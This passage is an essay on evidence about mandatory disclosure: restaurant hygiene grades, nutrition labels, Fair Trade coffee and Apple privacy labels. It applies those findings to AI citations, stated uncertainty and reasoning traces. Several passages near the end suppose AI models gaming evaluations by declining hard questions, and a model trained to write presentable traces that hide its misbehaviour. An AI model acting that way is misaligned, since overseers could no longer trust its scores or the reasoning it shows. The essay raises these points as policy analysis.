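*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates it identified about adopting restaurant grades. Nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, adopted grades after the study that reported this figure appeared. Fung, Graham and Weil had also based their account of restaurant grading entirely on Los Angeles.

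Ho and colleagues had assumed the figure was right, but began to doubt it while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fluctuated so much that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect in their trial. To see how the Los Angeles study had detected an effect, they replaced its five years of hospital records with 26 and added decades of reported illnesses.

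The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and was already fading when Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Between 1997 and 1998, reported salmonella cases fell from 20 to 16 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and from 20 to 12 in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

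Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped the outbreak. They also used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, because restaurant grades shouldn't affect those. The full calculation for such a design is

*effect of grades = (change in food illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)*

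Ho and colleagues found that the original statistical model left out one term of this calculation. It assumed that food illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, although the first was falling and the second was rising. They added the missing term and used the rest of Southern California as "elsewhere". In both places, admissions for food illness had fallen by about 17% and admissions for other digestive illness had risen by 8% to 9%, so the estimated effect of the grades was close to zero.

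They also applied the original model to the other Southern California counties, as though those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the estimated effect was about as large as the one for Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall still stands out compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it isn't significant compared with the rest of southern California, but suggested that the benefits of the Los Angeles rule may have spread to neighbouring counties, for example if restaurant chains cleaned up all their kitchens at once. But Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. It would also be odd for Orange County to benefit twice as much as the county with the rule, so the outbreak is a much more likely explanation.

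Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the restaurants' scores or revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners used the grades and that restaurants got better ones. It is much less certain that anyone was safer. A rise in an AI model's score on a published test is ambiguous in the same way. The developer may only have prepared for the test, without making the model's advice safer for a patient who asks about ibuprofen.

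Where people see a grade also affects how much they use it. A diner who picks a restaurant on her phone may not see the grade in its window until she arrives. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes what happened when the review site Yelp began to display San Francisco's hygiene scores. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others. Yelp then added a warning that appeared only for low scorers, and their purchase intentions fell by a further 9%, although the warning was based on the same scores. Restaurants that received a warning also became less likely to earn a second one. These figures measure intentions rather than sales, but a chatbot that marked its unsupported claims might similarly change more decisions than one that only linked to its sources.

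### Salad dressing before and after the law

Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, American food makers could mostly decide whether to print nutrition facts. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) studied salad dressing, using labels and supermarket checkout data from before and after the law. While nutrition labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not.

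As the theory predicts, low-fat brands published their fat content, and a shopper could have guessed that an unlabelled dressing was fatty. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on disclosure, reports that the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content. When the law required labels on all of them, the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales. If shoppers had already drawn the right conclusion from the missing labels, they would have learned nothing new from the required ones, and sales would have stayed the same.

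Suppose a shop sells three dressings with 2, 10 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and only the first has a label. A sceptical shopper expects about 14 grams in either of the others and has no reason to prefer one. If the law requires labels on all of them, she can avoid the one with 18 grams. Compulsory disclosure helps even sceptical buyers when several quite different products are unlabelled.

Something similar could happen with citations. If the developer with the most accurate citations were the only one to publish its accuracy rate, users would learn that its product was good but couldn't tell the mediocre products from the bad ones. A rule that made every developer publish the same measurement would let users tell them apart.

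A salad dressing's label is on the bottle when the shopper picks it up, and any laboratory can check the figure. *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, a US Department of Agriculture article by Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, suggests that compulsory labels may at first change what manufacturers produce more than what people buy. A company that will soon have to print an embarrassing number can change the recipe before the label appears. This is encouraging for AI, because disclosure could improve products even if few users read it, as long as companies expect that somebody will, whether a customer, a journalist or a competitor.

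Rules can also encourage disclosure by letting sellers make claims. Dranove and Jin describe an earlier study by Ippolito and Mathios, which found that Americans switched to higher-fibre breakfast cereals after the authorities allowed health claims about fibre. The cereal makers evidently had health benefits they wanted to advertise. AI developers are already free to advertise accurate citations or a low rate of guessing, so something else must explain why they don't.

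### What shoppers paid for Fair Trade coffee

The Fair Trade label is a promise that farmers received at least a minimum price for their crop. Coffee drinkers can't taste whether they did, so they have to trust the certifying organisation, which inspects farms, examines contracts and tracks the coffee on its way to the shop. A promise that a reasoning trace is faithful is similar, because the buyer couldn't confirm either claim even after using the product for years.

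People say they like such labels but spend little on the products that carry them. In a 2006 survey cited in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015), more than 75% of US coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, and over half said they would pay an extra dollar. Yet Americans spent less than $5 each on all Fair Trade products in 2011. *The Socially Conscious Consumer?* (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) describes a similar gap for clothes. Shoppers say they care deeply about factory conditions, but the market for ethically made clothes is small.

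Hainmueller and colleagues ran two experiments in 26 stores of a US grocery chain to see how people spend their own money. The first tested the label alone. For four weeks, half of the stores put a Fair Trade label on their bins of two popular coffees, while the other half used a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name. Then the stores swapped labels. Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. Because the two labels looked so similar, shoppers were probably responding to the Fair Trade claim and not just to a bright label.

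In the second experiment, both coffees always had a Fair Trade label, but the stores took turns charging a dollar a pound more and explaining that the extra money supported Fair Trade.

| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Test price | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 | $12.99 | About 2% more |
| Coffee blend | $10.99 | $11.99 | About 30% less |

Past promotions suggest that an 8% rise in the price of either coffee would normally cut its sales by about a third. French Roast buyers therefore seem to have been willing to pay for Fair Trade, although the estimate is imprecise and a 13% fall in sales would also fit the data. Buyers of the cheaper blend were not willing to pay more, and some of them probably switched to the only other coffee at $10.99, which wasn't Fair Trade.

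At the stores' average volumes, the extra dollar would have brought in about $22 more a week from French Roast and $24 less from the blend, so a store would gain only by raising the price of French Roast alone. Similarly, many German consumers told researchers they wanted explainable AI, but few would pay much for it. The coffee results also show that a minority's willingness to pay can be enough to increase revenue if the seller can charge that minority separately.

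Coffee shops can easily sell certified and ordinary beans on the same shelf. An AI developer that sold raw reasoning traces as a premium feature would have to keep rivals from buying them, because the traces could help rivals copy its model. Coffee sellers don't face that risk when they sell Fair Trade beans.

### Privacy seals, labels and prompts

The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and let sites that passed display its seal. In research described by Dranove and Jin, Benjamin Edelman found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. He argued that TRUSTe issued certificates without much checking. Dishonest sites have the most to gain from looking honest, so a seal that is easy to get will especially attract them.

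Apple's privacy labels have a similar weakness. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to list the data each app collects on the app's App Store page, where people can read it before downloading. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and at launch the labels noted that Apple had not verified the information. In a 2022 study of 1,759 iPhone apps, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues examined those that claimed to collect no data. About four-fifths of them contained tracking software, which can sit unused, but roughly two-thirds contacted a known tracking company the first time they were opened.

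People may still have responded to the labels. The economists Bian, Ma and Tang compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no such labels at the time. They found that the average iPhone app's weekly downloads fell by about 14% after its label appeared, and by more if the app collected a lot of data or had close substitutes. If honest labels reduce downloads and nobody checks whether labels are accurate, developers who lie have an advantage over honest ones.

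Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the phone withholds the identifying number that advertisers rely on. In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that only about 4% of US users with the new software had allowed tracking. Estimates that counted only people who had seen the prompt were considerably higher. Meta told investors that Apple's changes would cut its revenue by about $10 billion in 2022.

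The figures show how much can depend on when people see a disclosure and what happens next. They don't show that people would pay for privacy, because refusing takes one tap and users usually lose nothing by it. A label requires people to find it, understand it and choose another app, while the prompt lets them refuse tracking and keep the app. Kollnig and colleagues also found that some developers still got around the prompt by fingerprinting, which means recognising a phone from details such as its model and settings.

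Apple could impose both measures because developers had almost no other way to reach iPhone users. No company has that kind of control over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run their own websites and apps.

### When sellers improve and when they game the measure

Dranove and Jin found that people respond when a rating is easy to understand and differs from what they already believed. General Motors employees choosing health insurance responded to overall scores but not to specific measures. Older Americans choosing private Medicare plans responded to how satisfied other customers were, but not to more objective measures of quality. People who vote for chatbots that give many links may also be relying on whatever signal is easiest to read.

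Disclosure can change very few people's choices. When the US government published ratings of health plans for its retired employees, only 0.7% of the retirees changed their choice. The ratings were worth about $160 a year to each retiree who did, but only $1.11 when averaged over all retirees. Few retirees reconsider their health plan at all, just as few people regularly reconsider which chatbot to use.

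Sellers may still notice small changes in demand. Dranove and Jin cite an estimate that a hospital with a heart-surgery score far below expectations stood to lose $1.4 million a year. After a Massachusetts law made the larger water suppliers mail customers a report on contaminants, those suppliers' violations fell by 30% to 44%, and their more serious violations by 40% to 57%. Most households can't choose another water company, so the fear of losing customers can't explain much of this drop. The companies probably feared complaints and embarrassment. This suggests that AI users who don't want to leave their chatbot could still influence its developer by complaining.

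Other sellers improved their ratings without improving the product. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s but adjusted them imperfectly for how ill the patients were, so hospitals could improve their results by avoiding the sickest patients. One study found that health outcomes got worse, especially for those patients. Nursing homes got worse on the measures that officials collected but did not publish. In Chicago, teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year, and cheating increased after low scores began to have consequences for schools.

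An AI model that declines hard questions can get a larger share of its answers right, just as a surgeon who turns away the sickest patients can report better results. A developer that trains its model to do well on published tests may also neglect what the tests leave out, such as how the model responds when a patient mentions her kidney disease only in passing. Leslie similarly warned in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005) that health insurers might chase the best grade even where the criteria didn't suit them, and that one standard grade means less when customers want different things.

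Publishing a measure may also achieve little unless those who do badly face consequences. In a study of schools in 42 US states, Hanushek and Raymond found that laws holding schools accountable for their results raised scores in maths and reading, but that publishing report cards alone did not. Los Angeles restaurants with bad grades lost customers to their neighbours, whereas most parents can't easily move a child to another school.

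Independent checks help only if the checker can be strict without losing future work. Some US drivers must have a garage test their car's emissions, and garages tend to pass cars to win future business. When the rating agency Fitch grew and competed harder with its rivals, corporate bond ratings became more favorable to issuers and less informative. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic face a milder version of this problem, because they depend on the companies for access and a very critical report could make the next agreement harder to get.

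Dranove and Jin found no consensus on whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh its costs. Disclosure worked better where somebody checked the information and sellers couldn't easily manipulate it.

### Where AI differs

Diners see a restaurant's hygiene grade before they order. Chatbot users first choose a product and later decide whether to trust each answer. Links, warnings and reasoning summaries come in time for the second decision but usually too late for the first, since a user may have subscribed months earlier. Test results could help people choose a chatbot, but few users read them.

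AI answers also vary much more than most products do. Two bottles of the same dressing contain the same amount of fat, and a kitchen that was clean in March is probably still fairly clean in April. A chatbot may give the patient good advice about ibuprofen and bad advice if she phrases the question differently. A single grade would average the chatbot's performance over the questions the tester chose, and her question might not resemble any of them.

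Measuring an error rate for each kind of question takes a lot of answers. At the usual 95% confidence level,

*margin of error = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of answers)*

If a chatbot gives bad advice 2% of the time, grading 100 answers leaves a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish it from a chatbot that gives bad advice twice as often. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes about 3,000 answers to that kind of question. Comparing hospitals by death rate is difficult for the same reason. Deaths are rare enough that a US government comparison could identify only 3% of hospitals as having unusually high or low death rates, according to Dranove and Jin.

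One advantage of testing AI is that testers can put 3,000 questions to a model in an afternoon without risking anyone's health. But having doctors grade the answers is expensive, and developers replace their models every few months, so the results soon go out of date.

A second difference is that developers may not know how good their own product is. A salad dressing maker can measure fat cheaply, and a restaurant owner can look in the fridge. No developer knows how often its chatbot is wrong about each drug and illness, or how often a trace reflects what produced the answer. A law that only requires companies to publish what they know would reveal little about either. Los Angeles avoided this problem because county inspectors scored the restaurants, whether or not the owners wanted to know the results. Regular outside testing would be the closest equivalent for AI.

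Gaming can also do more damage in AI than in restaurants. An owner who cleans the kitchen only for the inspector still has a clean kitchen for a few days, while a model trained to write more presentable traces may only hide its misbehaviour better.

Stated uncertainty probably comes closest to a hygiene grade, while reasoning summaries are more like the privacy labels that developers wrote for themselves.

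| What sellers disclose | Do buyers see it when they choose? | Who checks it? | How have sellers responded? | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes, at the door | County inspectors | Scores rose, but any effect on health is doubtful | Yes, though some cities adopted the rule later |
| Nutrition labels | Yes, on the bottle | Any laboratory can | Low-fat brands disclosed first | Yes, after a voluntary period |
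| Fair Trade labels | Yes, on the bin | A separate certifier | Some sell certified coffee beside ordinary coffee | No |
| Apple's privacy labels | Yes, on the download page | Mostly nobody | Many labels were wrong | Yes, under Apple's rules |
| Visible AI reasoning | Only once they use the product | Outsiders can't compare a summary with the hidden trace | Large developers moved from traces to summaries or never showed traces | Generally no |
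| AI citations | With the answer, but few people open them | Users can check single links, and researchers can check many | Links became common but often don't support the claim | Generally no |
| AI's stated uncertainty | With the answer | Independent firms test how often models guess | Some models now guess much less, while others still guess often | Generally no |
| AI company disclosure | Rarely, because it is in long reports | Outside assessors check parts of it | Many companies disclose selectively | Partly, mainly for severe risks and training data |
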